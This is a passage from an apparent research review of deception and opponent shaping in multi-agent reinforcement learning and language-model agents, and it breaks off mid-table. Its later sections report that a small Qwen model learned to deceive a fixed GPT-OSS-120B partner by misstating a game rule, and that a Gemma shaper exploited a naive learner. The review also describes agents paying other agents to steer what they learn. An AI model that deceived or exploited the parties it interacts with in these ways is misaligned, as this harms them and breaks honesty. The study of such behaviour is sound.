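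The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive when the action makes the true role seem less likely. In the example below, the observer initially gives a red player a 20 percent chance of being red, 20 percent of being green and 60 percent of being blue.

| Action | Chance if red | Chance if green | Chance if blue | ρ | New belief that player is red | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk towards trees | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.69 |
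| Shoot towards general | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 60% | −1.10 |

Agents couldn't see what an observer believed, so they had to learn to predict it. An action that revealed an agent's role to an observer who knew where the general was might reveal nothing to one who didn't.

The researchers trained four sets of agents with the bonus for red and four without it. Blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. A blue player that knew only its own role and the size of each team would have averaged 0.659, so blue players facing the deceptive agents did worse than if they had ignored everything they saw. But the 95 percent confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

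Misleading others didn't help red much. On a scale from −10 to 10, its final score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, and blue eventually did just as well as it had against red agents without the bonus.

This deception wasn't emergent, because the bonus rewarded it directly. Red agents without the bonus didn't become deceptive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been less useful in this game than they expected, or too hard to learn.

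The green player surprised the researchers by learning to disguise its role, although it had no bonus and no stake in what happened to the general. They suspect that red had learned to pretend to be green, which made blue hostile to green players, and that green then had to hide its role to survive. They didn't test this explanation.

### Buyers and sellers who anticipate each other

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that can reason about how others will interpret their actions. A buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees the choice and how far away each fruit was, but not how much the buyer likes each one. The seller then sets prices for a second round, in which the buyer has to buy one of the fruits.

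The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices. Its payoff is the value of the fruit minus the distance in the first round, and the value minus the price in the second. A naive buyer considers only the current round, so it walks to the apple when the apple's value exceeds its distance. A seller that expects this can infer a lot about the buyer's values from the choice.

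Suppose that the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and that the buyer values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. If the buyer always takes the option it prefers, the two first choices lead to the following payoffs:

| First choice | First-round payoff | Seller's inference about the orange | Price of the orange | Second-round payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 0.5 | Worth at least 9 | About 9 | 0.5 | 1 |
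| Apple | −0.5 | Worth at most 9 | About 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

A buyer that anticipates the seller's reasoning therefore eats the apple it doesn't want and later buys the orange at a low price. In Alon and colleagues' version, buyers choose with some randomness but use the same trick.

The researchers then modelled a seller that expects this. When one fruit is very close, a strategic buyer will pick it whichever fruit it prefers, so the sceptical seller ignores that choice. If the buyer walks past a nearby orange to reach a distant apple, the seller treats this as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples. A buyer that anticipates the sceptical seller can deceive it only slightly, mainly when the fruits are about equally far away.

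A sceptical seller avoids false beliefs but can't recover the information the buyer is hiding. In the example above, a seller that ignores the first choice would still do best to charge about 5 for the orange, so the buyer gets a bargain anyway. Scepticism can also be a mistake if the buyer is naive, because the seller then ignores honest information. Alon and colleagues cite their earlier work on a repeated game, in which agents that overestimated each other's sophistication stopped trusting each other and earned less.

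The researchers gave each agent in this study a model of a slightly less sophisticated partner, and the agent calculated its best response to that partner. No agent received a reward for deceiving, and none discovered deception by trial and error. The study shows that deception can follow from self-interest and accurate predictions of a listener's reasoning, but not that an agent would learn to make those predictions by itself.

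### Why the listener matters

The table compares the experiments, with separate rows where a change in the set-up changed the result.

| Experiment | Conflict of interest | Listener | Deception rewarded directly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floreano and colleagues, unrelated robots selected individually | Limited space at the food | Evolving | No | False signals, which most listeners still approached |
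| Mitri and colleagues | Limited space at the food | Evolving | No | Robots hid the food, but not completely |
| Lewis and colleagues | Each wants more points | Fixed during training | No | Apparent feigned interest, frequency unknown |
| Cao and colleagues, selfish agents | Each wants more points | Learning | No | Meaningless symbols |
| Jaques and colleagues, no influence bonus | Social dilemma | Learning | No | Almost no response to messages |
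| Blumenkamp and Prorok, frozen team | Shared cells or paths | Fixed | No | False messages and a large gain |
| Same, team retrains | Shared cells or paths | Learning | No | No advantage for selfish agent |
| Same, separate areas | None over cells | Fixed | No | No benefit from messages |
| Aitchison and colleagues, bonus for red | Opposing teams | Learning | Yes | Worse guesses about roles, small gain for red |
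| Same, no bonus | Opposing teams | Learning | No | Red didn't deceive, but green did |
| Alon and colleagues, trusting seller | Price | Fixed rule of inference | No | Buyer misled seller |
| Same, sceptical seller | Price | Anticipates deception | No | Little further deception |

The largest gains from deception came when the listener couldn't adapt. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and only Blumenkamp and Prorok compared a frozen listener with a learning one in the same task. Their result agrees with the theory of cheap talk, in which a listener that understands the sender's incentives can't be fooled on average.

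In Floreano and colleagues' robot experiments, listeners could adapt to deception, but this didn't end it at once. Approaching blue light had been useful before false signals appeared, and in most runs hundreds of generations of selection weakened this response without eliminating it.

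## Does anticipating how others learn lead to cooperation or to exploitation?

Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent did so well partly because its training accounted for how its messages changed its teammates' actions. An agent can go further by accounting for how its behaviour changes what a partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" can be any other player. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines it as acting to manipulate another player's learning and thereby its later behaviour.

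Independent learners ignore how their actions affect what their partners learn. A shaper, which takes this influence into account, may accept a loss now to teach its partner to cooperate, but it can then exploit that cooperation.

### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first well-known shaping method, usually called LOLA. Suppose for simplicity that a single number defines each agent's policy, θ₁ for the first agent and θ₂ for the second, and that V₁ and V₂ are their expected returns. A naive learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise

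V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the learning step the other agent is about to take. If that step is small, a straight-line approximation gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ × ∂V₁/∂θ₂

LOLA assumes that the other agent is a naive learner with step size η, so Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂. Substituting this and differentiating with respect to θ₁, while treating ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant, gives the direction of the LOLA update:

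∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the naive learner's gradient. In the extra term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much the first agent would gain if the other changed its behaviour, and the last factor measures how much the first agent can change the direction of the other's learning.

Between players without memory, the extra term is zero with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Defecting always earns the other player exactly 1 point more, so nothing the first agent does can change what the other learns. Memory gives it some influence. Suppose the LOLA agent cooperates with probability c after its partner cooperated and with probability k after its partner defected, while the partner just cooperates with probability q. If both care about their long-run average payoffs, the returns are

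V₁ = 1 − [qc + (1 − q)k] + 3q

V₂ = 1 − q + 3[qc + (1 − q)k]

The partner's own gradient is 3(c − k) − 1, so it learns to cooperate once c exceeds k by more than a third. With all three probabilities at 0.5 and η = 0.2, the LOLA agent's gradients are:

| Probability of cooperating | Naive gradient | Extra term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After partner cooperated (c) | −0.5 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| After partner defected (k) | −0.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

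A naive learner would lower its probability of cooperating both after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects. The LOLA agent raises the first probability and lowers the second, which moves it towards tit-for-tat and soon gives the partner reason to cooperate. The calculation gives no weight to fairness or to the partner's payoff. If η were below 1/6, the agent would start to cooperate less once it was playing full tit-for-tat against a partner that always cooperated.

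### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents that remembered one round, with γ = 0.96 and payoffs of T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3. This dilemma is harsher than the usual one because each player gains only 1 point when a pair moves from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the same amount a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating. The table gives results from 50 training runs of each kind.

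| Both agents | Probability of playing tit-for-tat | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradients | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, exact gradients | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive, gradients estimated from play | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA, gradients estimated from play | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The naive learners defected almost all the time. The 20 percent figure for them can't mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated, since that would have raised their average reward to about −1.8. The LOLA agents came close to full cooperation, although nobody had built tit-for-tat into them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, reports that the researchers hadn't expected this.

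Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. These are the rewards for the agent in the left-hand column:

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A self-interested designer would choose LOLA whatever the other side used. The naive learner also benefits from meeting a LOLA agent, but it scores lower than the LOLA agent does (−1.54 against −1.28). This is a first hint that shaping can be used for more than cooperation.

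LOLA is hard to apply, however, because the standard version needs the other agent's exact policy parameters. It also needs second derivatives, which are noisy when an agent has to estimate them from play, and Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes. In their Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each agent has its own colour and earns 1 point for any coin, but when it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners took coins indiscriminately. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour, compared with the 50 percent expected of an agent that ignores colour. The figure fell to about 60 percent when LOLA agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

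### Returning good and bad treatment

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) presents a simpler way to get similar behaviour. The method uses the advantage, which is how much better an agent does after a particular set of moves than it does on average in that situation. A positive advantage makes an ordinary policy-gradient learner more likely to repeat its action.

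The derivation assumes that the partner also tries to maximise its own return, and that it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ₂). Here Q₂ is the value the partner can expect from an action, and β measures how strongly its choices respond to differences in value. The argument then has four steps:

1. The partner's choices depend on Q₂, and Q₂ depends partly on how the first agent will behave later. The first agent's gradient therefore gains an extra term, its advantage in each round multiplied by the gradient of the log probability of the partner's action.
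2. That log probability is βQ₂ minus a normalising term, which the derivation ignores. The first agent should therefore raise the value to its partner of actions that turned out well for itself, and lower the value of actions that turned out badly.
3. The partner's immediate reward has already been settled by the moves both made, so the first agent can change Q₂ only through its later actions.
4. Regrouping the terms by those later actions gives each one a modified advantage.

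In round t, the modified advantage is

A₁(t) + βγ × [sum of γᵗ⁻ᵏA₁(k) over earlier rounds k] × A₂(t)

The first term is the agent's ordinary advantage. The extra term multiplies the partner's current advantage by the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with older ones weighted less.

Take two agents that have been cooperating half the time at random, and count only immediate payoffs, which average 2 points. The first agent cooperated in the last round. If its partner cooperated too, it got 3 points, an advantage of +1. If the partner defected, it got 0, an advantage of −2. Now it chooses again. Averaged over the partner's next move, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1.5 for its partner, and defecting has the opposite signs. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the modified advantages are:

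| Last round | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperated | −0.5 + 0.81 × 1 × 1.5 = +0.7 | 0.5 − 0.81 × 1 × 1.5 = −0.7 |
| Partner defected | −0.5 − 0.81 × 2 × 1.5 = −2.9 | 0.5 + 0.81 × 2 × 1.5 = +2.9 |

The agent becomes more likely to help a partner that has treated it well and to hurt one that has treated it badly. This is reciprocity, although the agent still optimizes only its own reward.

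In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment played something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form to Advantage Alignment's under certain conditions, but Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives and so works in larger games. In a negotiation game, ordinary learners demanded as much as possible of everything. Agents trained on their combined reward cooperated with one another, but ordinary learners exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with one another and resisted a player that always made the highest demands.

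In a seven-player version of Harvest, five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two exploiters. The copies scored 1.63 on average, compared with 0.94 for the best of the other methods, though this was for the best agent out of ten training runs. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models, which the next section covers.

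The method has two limits. First, an agent needs to know its partner's rewards, because it has to estimate how good each outcome is for the partner. In the negotiation game, Duque and colleagues made the players' values public so that this knowledge wouldn't give their agents an unfair edge over ordinary learners. Second, the method preserves every Nash equilibrium, because the actions players take at an equilibrium have zero advantage, which makes the extra term zero. Two agents that already defect in every round therefore get no push towards cooperation.

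### Exploiting a slow learner

LOLA looks one step ahead, whereas *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) trains a shaper over 100 of its partner's learning steps. It treats the whole process as a larger game. In each turn, the shaper sees both players' current policies and picks its own next policy, the two play the original game, and the partner learns from the result. The shaper tries to maximize its total reward over all 100 turns. It can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or simulated evolution, so it needs no derivatives and no knowledge of how its partner learns.

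With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection −2, the average rewards were:

| Partner | Shaper's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA agent | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another shaper | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Both the naive learner and the LOLA agent would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. The naive learner did worse than that because it learns in small steps. The shaper played tit-for-tat until its partner was cooperating often. It then alternated between outright defection and a policy resembling extortion, under which cooperation was again the partner's best reply, so the partner was always adjusting to a policy the shaper had already dropped.

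Lu and colleagues then gave the shaper a partner that could see its next policy and calculate the best reply in advance. The shaper still earned −0.71, and it learned a policy close to the zero-determinant extortion that Press and Dyson had derived mathematically. A partner that adapts quickly can therefore avoid earning less than it could guarantee itself, but it can still earn less than the shaper.

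The result against LOLA is less secure than the one against naive learners. Lu and colleagues trained shapers with simulated evolution and with reinforcement learning, and reported the better result for each pairing. Only the shaper trained with evolution exploited LOLA. With reinforcement learning, both sides earned about −1, the reward for mutual cooperation. Still, one successful exploiter is enough to show that LOLA isn't safe from exploitation. Foerster and colleagues had left that possibility open when they found that a more elaborate version of LOLA gained nothing against the original.

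In the Coin Game, the shaper earned 44.26 and its naive partner −24.62, while two naive learners earned 4.25 each. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes this experiment as guiding the partner "toward socially optimal cooperation". The partner learned to take more coins of its own colour, but it earned far less than it would have with another naive learner. Two shapers earned 20.56 each, so the exploitative pair also earned less than half as much in total as two shapers did.

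### Language models as shapers

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried the same idea with copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, using payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, each model replied with a single letter for its move. The naive learner's prompt described the game and the previous round, and the researchers updated this learner after every 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which carried over across its partner's updates. They updated the shaper only after five of these 20-round episodes, so its training rewarded it for what its partner had learned in the meantime.

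The shaper thus had to infer its partner's learning from the context it was given. It never saw the other model's weights, and the counts didn't record the order of the moves. This was enough:

| Pair | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The naive learner ended up cooperating almost every time with a shaper that almost always defected, even though the learner could have earned ten times as much by defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that the shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the naive learner cooperating, and finally let it decline gradually. The naive learner may have failed to recover because by then it hardly ever tried defecting, so it had little chance to learn that defecting earned more.

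Extra information alone didn't produce this result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of outcomes that reset after each episode, both still earned 1. The result also didn't depend much on how cooperative the partner was at first, but showing the payoffs as a table in the prompt reduced the shaper's reward to 3.50 and raised its partner's to 0.53. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and partners while leaving the naive learner's mostly alone, so a shaper might do less well with unfamiliar partners without such tuning.

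The agents in this experiment could not send messages, but the shaper's early cooperation worked much like a false message. Its partner kept cooperating as if the shaper would cooperate in return, and the shaper benefited. That fits the biological definition of deception. There is also some evidence that it fits the intentional definition, which requires that the shaper cooperated in order to influence its partner. Shapers cut their cooperation faster when the partner was more cooperative to begin with, as one would expect if they cooperated only as much as they needed to. It is harder to say whether the partner had a false belief, since it might just have been slow to change a habit.

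The same method helped both agents when the shaper's payoffs favored cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, 90 percent of naive pairs settled on hunting hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper, both agents hunted the stag and earned 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that paid the shaper 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, the shaper taught its partner to cooperate and then cooperated too, and the partner earned 2.86. The shaper's payoffs therefore determined whether it helped or harmed its partner, and a naive partner had little protection.

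### Paying others to change

An agent can also influence a partner's learning by paying it. Suppose that one player in the usual prisoner's dilemma pays the other 1.5 points whenever the other cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer cooperates** | 1.5, 4.5 | 0, 4 |
| **Payer defects** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for the partner whatever the payer does, but the payer still does better by defecting. They end up with 2.5 and 1.5, which is unequal but better for both than mutual defection. If both players offer the same payment, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, and cooperation is the better choice for each.

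In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), agents learned how much reward to give one another as an incentive. Ordinary learners struggle with this because the giver loses something immediately but benefits only after its partner has learned from the incentive, usually several episodes later. Each agent therefore had a separate neural network that set its incentives. After the partner had learned from an incentive, the agent measured its own new reward, subtracted a penalty for the amount it had given, and adjusted the network accordingly.

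The results match the example. Two such agents learned to cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma. When one of them faced an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. In Escape Room, the lever game described earlier, the agents learned to reward whoever pulled the lever. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

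The Cleanup result is weaker evidence than it looks because *D3C* (2020), a study of a rival method, found that ordinary learners also did well in Yang and colleagues' simplified version of the game. It also describes the payment method as hard to scale, since each agent needs access to every other agent's policy, payments and returns. Yang and colleagues tested agents that estimated their partners' policies instead, and these agents solved Escape Room, but more slowly.

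Andrei Lupu and Doina Precup (2020) studied a simpler arrangement in Harvest, in which agents could give one another rewards as an ordinary action. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reports that gifts worked best when they came out of the giver's own reward. Lupu and Precup suggested two reasons: agents attacked one another more early in training, and they experienced generosity sooner, which taught them restraint. But the method required a very large number of opportunities to give, and free-riders could take gifts without giving anything back.

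Chelărescu worries mainly that payments let one agent influence what another learns. In Harvest, an agent with unlimited rewards to give could pay the others to stay in one part of the map, so that they never learned where most of the apples were, and keep those apples for itself. Such a payment can affect more than a lie about a particular fact would, because it can change which habits the other agents form and which facts they are able to discover. Yang and colleagues raise a similar worry about misuse, and their agents couldn't refuse a payment.

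This is a fair trade if the agent receives enough to make up for the apples it misses. The agent has been deceived if the payments stop once it has learned to stay away, or if it would have refused them had it known about the apples. Chelărescu's review doesn't report an experiment in which an agent learned to deceive another in this way. The evidence is mostly warnings in papers whose experiments used agents of the same kind, while Chelărescu argues that the danger is in mixed groups. Possible defences include letting agents refuse payments from a partner with a bad reputation and punishing those that gain unfairly, though an agent would need some way to tell a dishonest gain from an honest one.

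### When both sides shape

In the prisoner's dilemma, two shapers usually cooperate. Two LOLA agents earned −1.04 each, and two of Lu and colleagues' shapers earned −1.01 each by playing something close to tit-for-tat. Shapers that simply train against each other are independent learners in the larger game, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues first trained each shaper against naive learners, which adapted slowly and which it learned to exploit, and then gradually increased how often it met other shapers, which could exploit it in the same way.

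A more basic problem with LOLA is that each agent assumes the other is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape their partner without having to adapt to being shaped themselves, and it proposes a way to make the two agents' assumptions consistent.

Anticipating how others learn can be disastrous in Chicken. In the version Lu and colleagues used, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 point, and the one who swerves loses 1. If both go straight, they crash and each loses 100. LOLA agents learned to go straight early on, to teach the other driver to swerve.

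| First driver | Second driver | First driver's reward | Second driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| Lu and colleagues' shaper | Same kind of shaper | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Lu and colleagues' shaper, random starting policy | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| Lu and colleagues' shaper, chosen starting policy | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The threat to go straight works against a naive learner. When two LOLA agents meet, both make the threat, neither gives way, and they crash most of the time. The last two rows show that the outcome depends heavily on who commits first. Lu and colleagues' shaper normally started with a random policy, and by the time it could respond, the LOLA agent was already going straight, so the shaper did better to swerve. When the shaper could choose its opening policy, it did better than the LOLA agent.

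Garcia Segura and colleagues paired their language-model shapers only with naive learners, so their study doesn't show whether two shapers would settle on cooperation, as in the prisoner's dilemma, or each keep trying to make the other give way.

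## Do language models learn to defect when trained for their own reward?

In Garcia Segura and colleagues' experiment, two copies of a small language model, each learning from its own reward, ended up defecting against each other in every round. Simpler learners often do the same, but they start from random moves, whereas a language model has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, including discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and its developers have usually trained it to be helpful. It may therefore cooperate at first, and training on its own reward may or may not change that. A population of models can also become less cooperative without any training, if people switch to whichever models earn more.

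### How models play before they train on a game

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not it reasoned before answering. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

The models did much better when they kept the same partner and had an 80 percent chance of another round, earning on average 59 percent of the possible gain from replacing universal defection with full cooperation. Changing the chance of another round to 70 or 90 percent made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. A strategic player could have cooperated at all three settings, because with this study's payoffs (T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0), grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever that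 chance is at least 50 percent. The similar results therefore don't show that the models cooperated out of habit.

Other experiments are better evidence that models cooperate out of habit. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the larger models cooperated nearly every time in a prisoner's dilemma whose moves were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs changed. When the labels became "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an inconsistent mixture. A player choosing its best reply from the payoffs would have ignored the labels. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also reports high rates of cooperation that barely change with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating.

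*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five production models in a game where a group must pay to avoid a disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps all 40 units with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). Paying is therefore better for the group only when the risk is above 50 percent. When people played this game in an earlier study, half of the groups met the target at 90 percent risk, and none did at 10 percent.

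Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk, which cost them money and helped nobody. Huynh and colleagues then added a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows average payments per player for prompts without moral wording.

| Model | No risk, goal not stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
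|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the pointless payments, which may help explain why Tewolde and colleagues' models, with similar instructions, were so much less cooperative. But only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the full share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 units to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing everything, so the payments at zero risk are the clearer sign of habit. When asked separately, three of the models also correctly identified which strategy had the higher average payoff at each level of risk, but they kept paying about the same amount.

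The models responded to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players, and the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best strategy happened to be paying an equal share. Three models almost stopped paying once the outcome was settled, but Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 continued. With partners who always paid the maximum, Grok 4.20 paid another 16 units after the pool had reached its target. Some of these extra payments may have been due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

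### Costly help for another agent

Some models follow their own incentives closely when the choice is simpler. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studied whether an agent would accept a loss to check for a danger facing another agent. Moral hazard here means that an agent may not make a worthwhile effort because it bears the burden while others get most of the benefit.

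An agent could earn 0.35 points by answering a question of its own. Alternatively, it could give up those points and pay a fee k to find out which of another agent's options was unsafe. Checking led to team success, worth 1 point in total, of which the first agent received a share α. It therefore gained by helping only if

α > 0.35 + k

With a fee of 0.1, an agent gives up 0.45 points to help and produces a benefit of 1 point, so the team gains. But if the agent receives only 30 percent of that benefit, helping leaves it 0.15 points worse off.

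GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was five percentage points below the threshold and always helped when it was five points above. Nemotron-3 Ultra was almost as consistent. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs equally well but helped in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. In its written explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

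Fable 5 didn't show this generosity in the full game, where its partners were also models and each agent had to find, pass on and use the information. There, it checked for the other agent in 56 percent of cases when checking was free, but in only 6 percent when the fee was 0.15.

### Ordinary training can also reduce cooperation

Training can make a model less cooperative even when nobody rewards it for its score in a social dilemma. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven small models at three stages of training: after initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds together in a range of social dilemmas.

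In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, with the most favourable payoffs and the last 40 rounds visible, the models cooperated 54 percent of the time after initial training, 16 percent after the example answers and 12 percent after the final stage. Across six games, showing the models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point after initial training, 8 after the example answers and 11 after the final stage.

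The models may not have strongly preferred cooperation at the start. In the three-player dilemma, the initial versions cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time whatever the payoffs, which is close to random choice. They cooperated much more often in other games, so random choice can't explain all the results.

### Self-play on the agent's own reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Dereck Piche and colleagues tested whether training on an agent's own reward removes the cooperation it starts with. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, in three games of ten rounds:

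- **Repeated prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, so that the models couldn't rely on what they had read about it.
- **Split No-Comm:** two agents divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each agent, and both can see all the values.
- **Trust-and-Split:** two agents divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.

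In the two splitting games, each agent says how much it wants. If the claims add up to more than the items available, the agents share the items in proportion to their claims. In Trust-and-Split, the agents see each other's hands and claims before the next round, so they can discover lies and respond to them.

Each agent played against a copy of itself. GRPO, the policy gradient method used for training, scored the agent's choices by comparing its reward with its rewards in other games that began under the same conditions.

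Every model family ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with more than the mutual-defection payoff and drifted down towards it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models did better for a while before they collapsed, whereas the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. Agents in Split No-Comm learned to demand as much as possible of every item, even the items their partner valued more. Games of random length gave the same results as games of fixed length, so knowing when the game would end doesn't explain the defection.

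In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands, and then each claimed all ten coins. When both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other. Hands vary from round to round, so each agent averages 27.5 points. If the agent with the losing hand instead asked for nothing each round, its partner would get 100 points, and both would average 50.

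For comparison, Piche and colleagues trained cooperative agents by rewarding each for the pair's combined score. These are the average rewards per round, with the row player's first:

| | Other is cooperative | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| **Greedy** | 50.6, 17.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in which exploiting a cooperator earns only 0.7 points more than cooperating with one, while cooperating with a greedy partner earns 10 points less than being greedy too. A grim-trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is at least (50.6 − 49.9)/(50.6 − 27.5), or about 0.03, and the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.96. Players that patient could easily have sustained cooperation, but they would have had to reach it first. An agent with the losing hand that gives up its claim loses 5 points immediately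 and gets nothing back from a partner that hasn't learned to do the same.

The agents could be completely selfish and still send honest messages, because lying probably wouldn't have earned them more reward. A partner that will claim every coin whatever it hears can't be misled into claiming fewer.

### A partner that couldn't learn

Piche and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit its partner in Trust-and-Split, and the gap between their rewards kept growing.

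Some of the messages were now false. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the small model had scissors, and both agents had this information. The small model wrote that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and that its partner should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its written reasoning covered the arithmetic of the split but not whether its partner might be lying.

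Nobody had told the small model to lie or rewarded it specifically for false statements. The lie led its partner to act against its own interest, so it counts as deception in the biological sense. The evidence for the intentional definition is weaker, because the researchers didn't check whether the model would stop lying if it could no longer influence its partner. They report that it "sometimes" misstated the rule, but they don't give a frequency. Some of its gains may also have come simply from demanding more coins than a generous partner did.

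The lie was about a public rule, and it succeeded because GPT-OSS-120B did not check the rule, though it could have. The larger model was using low reasoning effort, and a higher setting might have protected it. The result held over three training runs. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, produced the same kind of exploitation after about 150 steps. *SODE* (2026) describes a related weakness in models trained to follow instructions, which tend not to retaliate against a defector.

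As in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, false messages appeared when the listener couldn't adapt. But Piche and colleagues changed both the partner's identity and its ability to learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fixed listener.

### Training models to reciprocate

Advantage Alignment, the method that rewards agents for returning good and bad treatment, worked much better. With it, Qwen models learned to play something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Split No-Comm, they earned 109.8 points each against one another, compared with 82.5 for two greedy agents. The results in Trust-and-Split were:

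| Partner of the Advantage Alignment agent | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
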